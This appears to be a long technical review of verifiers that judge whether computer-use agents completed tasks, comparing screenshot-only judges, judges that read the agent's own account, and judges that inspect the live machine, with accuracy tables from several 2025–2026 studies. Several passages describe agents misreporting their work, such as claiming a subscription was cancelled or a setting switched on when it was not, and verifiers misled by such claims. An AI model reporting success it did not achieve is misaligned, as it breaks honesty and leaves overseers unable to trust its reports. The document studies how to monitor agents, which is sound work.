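| Screenshot | Exported as a PDF | Saved in the Board folder |
|---|---|---|
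| 0: The report | 1 | 0 |
| 1: Export menu with PDF highlighted | **8** | 0 |
| 2: Dialog with an empty name field | 4 | **9** |
| 3: Dialog with the name filled in | **7** | **9** |
| 4: The report, with the dialog gone | 5 | 3 |

The verifier would examine screenshots 1 and 3 for the file format and 2 and 3 for the folder. A verifier that saw only the last screenshot would see none of these three. One that received hundreds of screenshots at once might overlook the folder name. When screenshots tie for the last available place, the later one gets it, since it is more likely to show the current state.

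The verifier then scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the selected screenshots. A model that reads both together may use the screenshots to fill gaps in the agent's account and credit the agent with support it never had. Scoring the text separately exposes those gaps. If the text and the screenshots conflict, the verifier goes by the screenshots.

In one run, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The screen showed the brand "Cardon", but the agent recorded it as "Caron" in its action history. The verifier noticed the difference and deducted a point. A verifier that saw only the screen might have missed this error. But the error matters to the user only if it led to the wrong product, which the Amazon pages would probably have shown too. The wrong CIDEr figure is better evidence for the design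 because that error reached the user and appeared nowhere on the screen.

The verifier fails a statement if the screenshots contradict it, if it has no basis at all, or if it rests on an incomplete search, such as naming the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its divisions. If the dialog in the invented run clearly showed "Downloads", it would contradict the agent's claim about the Board folder. If the folder name was cut off, the claim would have no support and should also fail. In that case, the WebVoyager evaluator would instead follow its prompt and believe the claim.

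A separate pass checks for side effects, which a rubric written in advance cannot cover. One agent had to compare two shops' shipping options for a car part and add the part to a shopping cart.

The Universal Verifier reports two results. The process score is

r_proc = points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that did everything right until it hit a login page it could not pass would get a process score of 1 and a failed outcome. To reduce random variation, the verifier can repeat the last stages, taking the median process score and a majority vote on the outcome. This is all much more work than a single prompt. One run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, even without the repeats.

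### Agreement with human judgement

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106 more. These are the results for outcomes:

| Verifier and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False approvals | False rejections | Kappa, 106 runs | False approvals | False rejections |
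|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier saw the agents' final answers and action histories and still approved very few failures. This is the best available evidence that a verifier can read an agent's account without accepting it, and it weakens the argument that withholding the agent's text is the only safe option.

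The comparison does not show that the text made the verifier better, because the three systems also differ in their rubrics, screenshot selection and scoring. Rosset and colleagues did not publish results for a version without the actions or the answer. They attribute most of the advantage to how their verifier handles evidence, especially screenshots. A screen-only verifier could, in principle, use the same rubric and relevance matrix.

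The choice of model also matters a great deal. Switching the WebVoyager evaluator from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false approvals from 45% to 10% on the 140 runs but raised its false rejections from 24% to 44%. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, it approved 36% of the failures, not far below the WebVoyager evaluator's 45% with the same model, though it halved the false rejections to 12%. The Universal Verifier's design separates good runs from bad ones better with either model, but its near-zero false approval rate depends on both the design and a strict model.

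That strictness led the Universal Verifier to reject nearly a third of the successful runs in each set. This may be acceptable for training, because Yang and colleagues found false approvals more harmful than false rejections. But an agent that had to satisfy this verifier before stopping would often have to redo finished work.

The rates in the table imply that Fara-7B succeeded in only about 17% of the 106 runs, so more than a third of the verifier's approvals of those runs were wrong. The WebVoyager evaluator with GPT-4o did far worse, with more than three-quarters of its approvals wrong by the same calculation.

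These errors can change benchmark scores considerably. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original evaluator gives Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gives it 37.9%. The second figure is probably too low, because the verifier rejects many successes. If its error rates on either labelled set also held on this benchmark, the true success rate would be roughly 50 to 55%.

### Human labels that changed after the verdict

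Both kappas for the Universal Verifier are probably too high. The 140 runs were its development set, and scores on data used for tuning tend to be higher than scores on new data. The expert who designed the verifier refined it over 32 experiments by checking versions against the labels for these runs, and the people who made the labels followed the same guidelines about what counts as success.

The kappa of 0.58 on the 106 runs has a different problem, because it uses labels given after annotators had read the verifier's verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. At least two annotators had first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output. Against those blind labels, kappa was 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had considered successful.

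Annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements after seeing the verifier's reasons, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. The published rates imply that the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 30 to about 17, while the number the verifier approved stayed about the same. The verifier's apparent false rejections fell mainly because annotators relabelled runs as failures.

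Many of these corrections were probably right. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met a list of conditions. The annotator accepted its choice because it had set the search filters properly, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same results. In another run, the annotator had accepted a plausible list of services at a UPS pick-up point, then went back and found that no screenshot mentioned them. Anyone can check such facts, and people who review long runs do overlook them.

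But people also tend to defer to a detailed and confident argument, and the experiment cannot show whether annotators were correcting mistakes or deferring to the verifier. Testing this would require showing some annotators equally detailed arguments for a wrong verdict. The other verifiers in the table are also at a disadvantage, because Rosset and colleagues compared them with labels that had shifted towards the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

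The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other also depends on which labels are used. In the blind stage, annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, while the verifier agreed with them at 0.39. After they had seen the verifier's output, their agreement with one another was 0.53, and the verifier's agreement with them was at least as high. Rosset and colleagues publish both sets of results. The blind figures are the safer measure of how well the verifier predicts independent human judgement. The later figures may better reflect what happened in the runs, but nobody has established by how much.

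Careful annotation does not remove the problem. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 runs that annotators of AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark for judges of web agents, had labelled as successes. The expert considered 8 of them failures, including one in which the agent had chosen a picture of a phone screen when the task called for a desktop screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit, protects its labels from a verifier's influence by keeping the labellers apart. Two models from different companies label 150 runs without seeing each other's output. Two groups of people then independently review 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagree, and a majority vote settles any remaining differences. The drawback is that a good argument cannot correct an oversight the labellers share.

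### Experiments that hide the steps

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between a text record and a recording of the screen. On its platform, users submit a web task, two agents attempt it, and the user votes for the better run. For 25 of these tasks, GPT-4o also chose the better run or called a tie. It matched the user's vote 79% of the time when it read only the agents' text, 68% with the text and a recording of the screen, and 48% with the recording alone.

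This result appears to count strongly against judging from the screen, though with 25 tasks the gap between 79% and 68% is only two or three votes. The votes are also noisy, since the majority choice of a new group of people matched the original vote only 63.2% of the time, mostly because of disagreement about ties. The larger drop to 48% is harder to dismiss, and one likely cause is the kind of task. The examples shown to users ask for news headlines, bus prices and a list of chess players, and a recording may never show the answer the agent gave. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and comparing two runs is a different task from deciding whether one run succeeded.

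The agents' text in this experiment included their goals, actions and assessments of whether each step had worked, so the experiment cannot show which part helped. Such text can also leave out relevant information. Anupam and colleagues ran agents on 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. The agent based on DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, apparently never noticed the banner, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other agent. A verifier that read only this agent's text would have had no evidence that the banner existed.

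Two studies from 2026 isolate the effect of hiding the steps more cleanly, but neither involves screenshots. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer support desk in text and introduced single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model shown only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

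Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

For the four hidden kinds of fault, Δ was 0 when the model saw only the reply. It was 1, a perfect score, when the model saw every step and was told to check each one, and 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. How a verifier uses the record evidently depends on its instructions as well as on how much it is shown.

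A verifier needs both the agent's statements and the evidence to catch a false statement, but the same experiment showed that it may not compare them even when it has the full record. In one kind of fault, the agent did everything correctly and then added an invented promise to its reply. The model that checked every step missed 41 of these 50 false statements. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The model went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The study used a small model and only four invented sentences, so the exact rate means little, but the result helps explain why the Universal Verifier has a separate stage for comparing claims with evidence.

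*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger verifier, Sauron, on the work of a personal assistant agent. Sauron can search both the text record of the run and the files and data left at the end. Hiding the record lowered its F1 score from 0.96 to 0.81. In a separate test with planted faults, access to the record raised the share of faulty runs that a rival verifier, Gandalf, detected from 52% to 74%, and cut the share of clean runs it wrongly flagged from 43% to 7%. Many of the planted faults were visible only in the record, so this test was bound to reward access to it.

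These results are limited evidence about screen-only verifiers. In a text environment, the record contains the results that each tool returned, so hiding it removes the evidence of what happened along the way. A screen-only verifier still has much of that evidence in its screenshots. Both studies give good reasons not to judge a run from its final reply or end state alone, but neither measures what a verifier loses when it has every screenshot and lacks only the agent's words.

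Sanayei and colleagues also found that the full record could be useless for detecting some of the most important failures. When the agent's claims conflicted with the stored data, Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even though it had the record and could inspect the data. It did no better when an action had silently failed to change anything. Sauron, which checks each claim against its original source before relying on it, detected nearly all failures of both kinds.

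## The case for inspecting the computer itself

Screen-only and full-record verifiers both judge a recording, and what it contains depends on what the agent chose to do. If the agent never opens a folder, neither the screenshots nor the action log will show what is inside. A verifier can therefore miss a failure even if it reads every frame correctly and the agent is honest. The agent's text doesn't help much, because an agent that never looked for the saved file is guessing when it reports success.

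Supporters of live-state checks want the verifier to look for evidence that screenshots can miss. Edits may be unsaved in an open window, a file may be in the wrong folder, or a setting may revert when the program closes. *Interactive Reward Agent* sorts its 321 desktop runs by where the deciding evidence is. In 192 the verifier has to open an output file, in 89 it has to find a setting or other state that the screen doesn't show, and in the remaining 40 the interface is usually enough. The benchmark's designers wanted to test this kind of inspection, so the proportions don't show how common hidden evidence is in ordinary use.

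The screen can also make finished work look unfinished. In one of these runs, the agent had to copy customer numbers into a new spreadsheet column and pad them with zeros to seven digits. It did this from the command line, and the open spreadsheet window never refreshed. A verifier given the first and last screenshots rejected the run, while one that read the file found every row correct.

### What one screenshot can and cannot settle

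*Screenshots Are Not State* puts the objection in mathematical form. Let *Y* be 1 if the complete state of the computer at the end of a run satisfies the task, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *S* be what the active window displays and *O* the screenshot of it. The result covers cases where the deciding fact lies outside the window, in a closed mail folder for instance. It assumes that in such cases, once *S* is known, the pixels reveal nothing more about success:

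I(Y; O | S) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A verifier *f* that works only from the screenshot can't extract information that the screenshot lacks, so its verdict is also unrelated to *Y* once *S* is fixed. It follows that

Pr(f(O) = pass and Y = 0 | S) = Pr(f(O) = pass | S) × Pr(Y = 0 | S).

The chance of a false approval is the chance that the verifier approves this screen multiplied by the chance that a run ending on this screen has failed. Suppose 100 runs of the invented PDF export end with the report on screen and the dialog gone, and 25 of them saved to the wrong folder. A verifier that approves 80% of runs with this screen will, on average, approve 60 of the 75 successes and 20 of the 25 failures. Its recall (the share of successes it approves) and its false approval rate (the share of failures it approves) are therefore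 both 80%. A stricter prompt lowers both rates together, and only a verifier that never approves this screen avoids false approvals.

The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The result also doesn't establish how often a verifier would be wrong. If only one in a thousand runs that end on a given screen has failed, a verifier can approve that screen and rarely be wrong.

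The same argument covers a whole sequence of screenshots if *S* stands for everything the screen displayed during the run, but the assumption is then much harder to satisfy. In the PDF example, the assumption fails if the export dialog showed the folder name legibly. It may still hold if the name was cut off, or if the program accepted the click and then failed to write the file. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to judging from the last screenshot alone, but it applies to a verifier that sees every screenshot only where success and failure would have produced the same recording.

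The paper offers partial evidence on how often that happens. Its author, Richard Abrich, runs the company that sells the tool the paper evaluates. Abrich trained a small visual verifier on the first and last screenshots of desktop runs and tested it on 160 runs in four applications not in the training data. He measured AUROC, the probability that the verifier rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC rose from 0.627 with one screenshot to 0.791 with two, though some of that gain may come from new training data rather than the second screenshot. In the image editor GIMP, where an edit usually changes the picture, it rose from 0.504 to 0.909.

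After calibration, the two-frame verifier flagged 52% of the failures and 7% of the successful runs. Abrich attributes about 45% of the failures to files, mail folders or settings that screenshots alone could not show. That figure is probably too high for a verifier such as ZeroGUI's, because a frame from the middle of the run may show what the first and last do not. Nobody has measured what share stays hidden when a strong model sees every frame.

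### Checks written as scripts

A script can directly read the facts that determine whether a task is complete. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. For each application, a coding agent wrote a module of commands that query the program's state through the most reliable channel available, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. One task is to create a hierarchy of objects in the 3D program Blender, and one of its checks uses the saved file to confirm that the object Head has Torso as its parent. The average task has about seven checks, and the score is the share that pass.

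Wei and colleagues compared these checks with human judgement on 120 completed runs. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while a model-based verifier matched it on 95. Both used the same checklist. The gap was smaller on single items, at 97.3% for the scripts and 92.2% for the model, but one wrong item can reverse the verdict on a whole task. The model tended to miss small mistakes on crowded screens. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost right in a screenshot but is obvious in the file.

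The model-based verifier first read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide which steps probably contained evidence, so this was not a test of judging from screenshots alone. It then scored each criterion from the screenshots of those steps and could request more. Some of its 25 errors may therefore have come from relying on the agent's account and choosing the wrong screenshots.

The choice of tasks also favoured the scripts. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with at least one criterion that a script could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. In applications where saving matters, the test system also tries to save the agent's work before the checks run, so they may miss a forgotten save, one of the failures that motivate live-state checks.

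The scripts needed substantial repair before they did this well. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each script's verdict with that of a model that had inspected the run. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of the 76 within three attempts. On the 120 runs with human labels, the scripts' agreement with those labels rose from about 85% to 94%. Without the repairs, their lead over the model-based verifier would have been about 6 percentage points instead of 15. The procedure can't find errors that the script and the model share, since it starts from their disagreements.

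One such fault involved darktable, a photo editor. The agent had to import three images, tag them all and give them different star ratings. It did everything correctly in 53 steps, but the script failed it on four of ten criteria. The script looked for the list of tags in one database file, while the current version of darktable keeps it in another. The query returned an error, and the script counted the error as a missing tag.

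### Verifiers that use the computer

Much of the state that a screenshot doesn't show can be reached in a click or two. The first version of Abrich's *Screenshots Are Not State* reported that agents restarted after a crash often entered the same record twice. By mistake, those agents could see buttons and links but not the text of the page. When Abrich let them read the text, none of 32 duplicated a record, and 12 of them found the saved record only after opening a list or search page. An interactive verifier can open such a page too, without anyone writing a script for the task in advance.

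*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier of this kind called VAGEN. It starts with the task, the last screenshot and a list of what the agent did. Another model writes this list from the agent's text, keeping the observations and actions but dropping the plans, which may be wrong. VAGEN gives its verdict at once if this evidence is clear. Otherwise it looks at earlier screenshots, and turns to the live machine only after that. There it can run shell commands or Python code and use the mouse and keyboard.

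One of their cases shows why the last stage matters. A user of the Ubuntu operating system wants to stop notifications and asks the agent to switch on Do Not Disturb. The agent opens the notification panel, where the switch is off, and clicks on it. The panel closes, the next screenshot shows only the desktop, and the agent announces that the mode is on. VAGEN then proceeds as follows:

1. It retrieves the screenshot of the open panel and sees that the switch was off before the click.
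2. It retrieves the next screenshot, which shows the desktop and gives no sign of whether the click worked.
3. It takes a new screenshot of the live machine and notices a message about software updates, which makes it suspect that notifications are still on.
4. It tries to reopen the panel but opens the power menu by mistake, and presses Escape.
5. It clicks on the date and time at the top of the screen. The panel opens, and the switch is still off.
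6. It checks the system settings with shell commands and reports a failure with high confidence.

A strict screen-only verifier would probably have rejected this run too, since no frame shows the switch turned on. But it would also have to reject a successful run in which the panel closed just as quickly. A verifier that can reopen the panel can tell the two runs apart.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN against human labels on OSWorld. On runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for ZeroGUI's screen-only method using the same model. The published figures imply false approval rates of about 11% for VAGEN and 25% for the screen-only method. On runs by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, VAGEN was right 93.4% of the time and the screen-only method 86.7%, with implied false approval rates of about 5% and 10%. The screen-only method was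 at a disadvantage because Cui and colleagues gave it only the last 15 screenshots of runs that could take 50 steps.

Removing VAGEN's tools gives a cleaner measure of what access to the machine is worth. These accuracy figures use the benchmark's scripts as labels, which makes all of them lower:

| Verifier | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| Without shell and Python | 82.0% | 84.5% |
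| Without mouse and keyboard | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Without any access to the live machine | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| ZeroGUI's screen-only method | 77.2% | 78.9% |

Access to the machine added 5 to 6 points, and most of that came from operating the interface. Without it, VAGEN did barely better than the screen-only method, although it had a summary of the agent's actions and could choose which screenshots to view.

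### Clicking around or reading files

*Interactive Reward Agent* uses a model to propose conditions that must hold if the task is complete, based on the instruction and the first and last screenshots. The model then checks them one at a time with tools that run commands, read files or operate the interface. The score is the share of conditions that hold, and a run passes if it scores above 0.8. With up to five conditions, every one must hold, but a run with six can violate one and still pass, since 5/6 is about 0.83. The verdict can therefore depend on how finely the model divides the task into conditions.

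The paper compares three versions of the verifier. The first sees only the first and last screenshots, the second can also operate the interface, and the full version adds the proposed conditions and the tools for files and commands. Operating the interface improved both precision and recall for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, it raised precision but sharply lowered recall. A verifier that gets lost in menus may treat missing evidence as proof that the agent failed. The full version avoided this problem, and its accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 86.9% across the three models, compared with 76.3% to 78.8% for the version with only two screenshots.

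The stronger models also relied more on commands when they had them. GPT-5.5 used shell commands for 83% of its tool calls and the interface for 6%, whereas Qwen3.6 used the interface for half of its calls and made three times as many calls per task. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that the mouse and keyboard were more valuable, because commands are quick when the verifier can locate a program's data, and the interface is a fallback when it can't.

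Most of the improvement in this comparison came from recognising successes. The best passive verifier in the paper, which sees the last screenshot and the last two actions, approved 6% of the failures and 65% of the successes. The interactive verifier, using GPT-5.5, approved about 5% of the failures and 78% of the successes. ZeroGUI's method did worse than both, approving 19% of the failures and 56% of the successes. On tasks like these, a cautious verifier without access to the machine rejects most failures, but it also rejects much correct work whose results it can't see.

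Even with access to the machine, the verifier sometimes found the relevant evidence but misjudged what the user wanted. One user asked the agent to mirror a picture. The verifier found the flip in GIMP's undo history and approved the run, although the agent had never saved the picture and a save dialog was still open. Another user wanted Chrome to warn about unsafe websites. The verifier accepted the standard protection level, but the benchmark required the enhanced one.

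Both projects also trained agents using their verifiers' verdicts as rewards. With VAGEN, a small agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than with the next-best verifier, which also interacts with the machine. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, training on OSWorld tasks with the verifier's rewards gave a success rate of 34.0%, almost as high as the 34.9% from training with rewards from the benchmark's own hand-written scripts.

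### Two systems named VeriCUA

Two groups released systems called VeriCUA in October 2026. The one by Sun and colleagues relies on rules. Before writing a rubric, its verifier explores the application to find, for example, where a note-taking program stores its notes. It may mark a requirement as met only if it has attested evidence, such as the contents of a file, and as unmet only if separate checks agree. If an essential requirement remains unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains.

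With access to the live machine, this system made far fewer false approvals than either a vision-language judge or scripts that a model had written for each task:

| Verifier | AndroidWorld: accuracy | AndroidWorld: false approvals | OSWorld: accuracy | OSWorld: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| Model-written scripts | 82.4% | 16.9% | 75.9% | 25.9% |
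| VeriCUA, Sun and colleagues | 90.5% | 7.7% | 79.5% | 13.9% |

Some of this caution comes from abstaining, which the table counts as rejection. The system reached a verdict on 82% of the phone runs and 78% of the desktop runs. Its recall on OSWorld was 71.3%, slightly below the vision-language judge's 75.0%. The scripts had direct access to the machine but approved about as many failures as the judge did, so access alone did not make a verifier strict.

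Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the other VeriCUA on the idea that a verifier has to learn what to check and when to stop. In their example, a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to verify the task, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. A trained verifier searched for a single slide without notes, found one and stopped.

The system has two parts. A small model called the Judge lists the checks and decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and a separate agent called the Probe carries out the checks on the machine in at most two rounds. Training changes only the Judge. The reward is highest for a correct verdict without probing and somewhat lower for a correct verdict after probing. A wrong verdict after probing ranks next, then a wrong verdict without probing, and reaching no verdict gets the lowest reward. Training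 can't compare several attempts at judging the same finished run, as training methods for agents often do, because the first inspection may change the machine and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same state.

With a 4-billion-parameter Judge trained only on OSWorld runs, the system agreed with benchmark labels 82.0% of the time on OSWorld, 77.5% on phone tasks and 62.8% on web tasks. Its average of 74.1% beat the 68.1% achieved with prompted GPT-5.4 as the Judge. Training improved the small model's agreement by 8.3 points on OSWorld, 4.0 on phone tasks and only 1.3 on web tasks, so much of what it learned seems specific to desktop tasks.

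Using a weaker model to save money on live-state checks can cancel their benefit, because inspecting the computer is itself a computer-use task. When Wang, Lu and colleagues ran VAGEN with a 4-billion-parameter model instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with the labels on 65.3% of the OSWorld runs. ZeroGUI's screen-only method scored 71.5% with the same small model, although it had the advantage of combining four judgements by majority vote.

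### When the check is wrong

Defenders of visual verifiers reply that programmatic checks are often wrong too. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal and colleagues compared three verifiers with human judgement on 60 runs. Scripts written by a model agreed with people on 26 runs (43.3%). A visual verifier that gave a single verdict agreed on 49 (81.7%), and one that worked through a checklist with privileged facts agreed on 56 (93.3%).

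Agreement below 50% on a yes-or-no question means that reversing every verdict would have been more accurate. The darktable error suggests how a script can do so badly. The script's writer has to guess, before any agent has tried the task, where the result will appear and in what form. A wrong guess causes the same error on every run of the task, whereas a visual verifier can recognise a correct result in an unexpected place.

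Privileged facts are facts about a task that the verifier knows and the agent doesn't. If the task is to look up a patient's blood pressure, for instance, the value stored in the database would be a privileged fact. A verifier that has this value can look for it on the screen instead of working out the right answer. The 93.3% is therefore weaker evidence for judging from screenshots alone than it appears, because the verifier already had some of the information that a live-state check would provide. The checklist may also account for some of the improvement.

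The 26 runs don't show that scripts in general are unreliable, either. A model also wrote the scripts in *OpenComputer*, and after testing and repair their verdicts matched people's 94% of the time. The scripts that Sun and colleagues tested fell in between. The amount of testing probably explains much of this range, and someone has to do that testing for every application.

Scripts written by people make mistakes too. Cui and colleagues had two annotators review the OSWorld runs that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures. For the agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the annotators agreed that 34 of these runs were successes, so the scripts had rejected about one in seven of its successes. In one, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg".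 In another, the agent set Chrome's language to Korean with a shell command instead of through the menus, and the script did not recognise the result. The review found no false approvals.

Live-state checks can also look in the wrong place. On 24 runs of hospital office work, Abrich's tool reloaded one browser tab after the agent had finished, to see whether the data had been saved. Undetected errors fell from 17 runs to 11, but five of the eight runs the tool held back were correct. It wrongly held them back because the work was spread over several tabs. Some tasks also have no stored answer to look up. On 12 clinical tasks, the tool could confirm that a note existed and that an order had been saved, but not that the medical judgement was sound, so it approved none of them.

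### Cost, access and side effects

Verifying a task was only somewhat easier than doing it. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check an OSWorld run, while the agent took 28.5 to carry it out. VAGEN used fewer images than ZeroGUI's method (11.9 against 14.1), but it had to perform its steps in sequence on a running machine. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, the GPT-5.5 verifier used about 3,000 tokens per run with two screenshots and a median of 15,000 with full access. The mean with full access was nearly 60,000 because a few difficult runs took far longer than the rest.

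The verifier also needs permission to use the machine. A company can give it a virtual machine in a test environment, but the record that shows whether the task was done may be in a hospital's or a bank's database that only the website's operator can query. On phones, Cui and colleagues had to remove the shell and Python tools because the phone's system doesn't normally offer them. A verifier with a shell can also read private files unrelated to the task, or delete something by accident. Cui and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

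Inspection can also alter the evidence. When checking the mirrored picture, the verifier tried to close the open save dialog to see the canvas. In another case, it tried to restart the media player VLC to see whether a setting would survive, but missed the close button three times and read the configuration file instead. Cui and colleagues can restrict VAGEN to read-only actions, but they enforce this mainly through the prompt and a second model's judgement, not through the machine's permissions. VAGEN did only slightly worse without the restriction, which suggests that it seldom damages what it needs to see.

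The results in *Interactive Reward Agent* show why this matters for measuring verifiers. The project replayed the same 321 recorded runs for every verifier and ran the benchmark's scripts after the verifier had finished. The scripts counted 171 successes with the passive verifiers, 152 with the interactive GPT-5.5 verifier, and 157 and 164 with the other two interactive versions. Imperfect replay and unpredictable software may explain some of the difference, and the paper acknowledges that the verifiers may explain some too. Because the scripts run after the inspection, a verifier that spoiled a correct result and then reported a failure would be scored as right. Wang, Lu and colleagues avoid this in training by recording the outcome before the Probe interacts with the machine.

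## Whether withholding the agent's reasoning reduces bias

Supporters of verifiers that see only screenshots say that reading an agent's reasoning biases a verifier. If they are right, withholding the reasoning might lead the verifier to approve fewer failed runs, or it might help the verifier tell failed runs from successful ones. A verifier can approve fewer failed runs without getting any better at recognising them, for example by rejecting every run.

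Suppose a verifier scores each run and approves those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the verifier stricter, which prevents some false approvals and causes some false rejections. It doesn't change the verifier's discrimination, which is how reliably successful runs score higher than failed ones. Most verifiers output only a yes or a no, so nobody sees the threshold, and any change to the prompt can move it, including removing text.

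A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false approval rate).

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The measure assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. A verifier that approves 84% of successes and 16% of failures and a much stricter one that approves 50% of successes and 2% of failures both have a d′ of about 2. A verifier whose verdicts are unrelated to the outcome has a d′ of 0.

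Papers more often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Verifiers with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they approve failed runs. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine vision-language models as verifiers of 800 web runs. Two of them, o4-mini and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, had nearly the same F1 (86.5% and 85.7%), but o4-mini approved 6% of the failed runs and GLM-4.1V approved 31%.

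A judge's strictness can also drift on the same input. Mohammadi reran the judge that saw only a customer's request and the agent's reply, and it repeated only 289 of its 400 earlier decisions. Across the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the share of faulty runs it flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. It also flagged fewer correct runs, 23 out of 100 instead of 33, and still couldn't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. Someone who looked only at the faulty runs would have concluded that the judge had become much worse.

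### What ZeroGUI's test measured

Yang and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of runs by UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a small open model, and used it to compare versions of ZeroGUI's verifier. They also trained a separate agent on the rewards from each version and tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC.

| Verifier, with every screenshot | Precision | Recall | F1 | Trained agent's success rate |
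|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 56% | 24.0% |
| Without them | 53.7% | 61.7% | 57% | 25.6% |
| Without them, four unanimous votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 56% | 27.2% |

The number of false approvals for each truly successful run follows from precision and recall:

false approvals per success = recall × (1 / precision − 1)

For every 100 successful runs, the verifier approved 74.5 when it saw the agent's responses. Those made up 44.3% of its approvals, so it approved about 168 runs in all, including 94 failures. Without the responses, it approved 62 successes and 53 failures. Adding voting reduced these to 51 and 32.

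Withholding the responses prevented about 40 false approvals but also 13 correct ones. This is a large reduction in one kind of bias, but F1 barely changed, which suggests that much of the effect was stricter judging.

Yang and colleagues also compared giving the verifier only the last screenshot with giving it every screenshot. With every screenshot, precision rose from 47.5% to 53.7% and recall rose from 40.4% to 61.7%. This shows the verifier got better at telling completed tasks from failed ones, because a change in strictness alone would normally raise one measure and lower the other, as happened when the responses were removed.

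F1 is a crude guide to discrimination because it ignores correctly rejected runs. Calculating d′ requires the false approval rate, which depends on how many of the labelled runs succeeded, and Yang and colleagues don't publish that share. These are the values of d′ under four assumptions about it:

| Verifier | 10% succeeded | 20% succeeded | 30% succeeded | 40% succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot only | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
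| Every screenshot, with responses | 1.92 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Every screenshot, without responses | 1.86 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Every screenshot, without responses, four votes | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 0.82 |

If about one run in five succeeded, withholding the agent's responses made the verifier stricter and had almost no other effect. If two in five succeeded, it nearly doubled d′, which measures how well the verifier distinguishes successes from failures. The lower share seems more likely because this agent solved 17.7% of OSWorld's tasks and GPT-4o wrote the new tasks to resemble them, though the new tasks may have been easier. Based on the published figures, withholding the responses probably made the verifier much stricter and may have improved its discrimination somewhat.

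### Why training can still benefit

The agents trained on stricter rewards did better, although F1 was about the same. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a reward teaches an agent more than the lack of one. The way ZeroGUI turns rewards into training suggests two further reasons.

ZeroGUI has the agent attempt each task 64 times and compares the reward *R* for each attempt with the rewards for the others:

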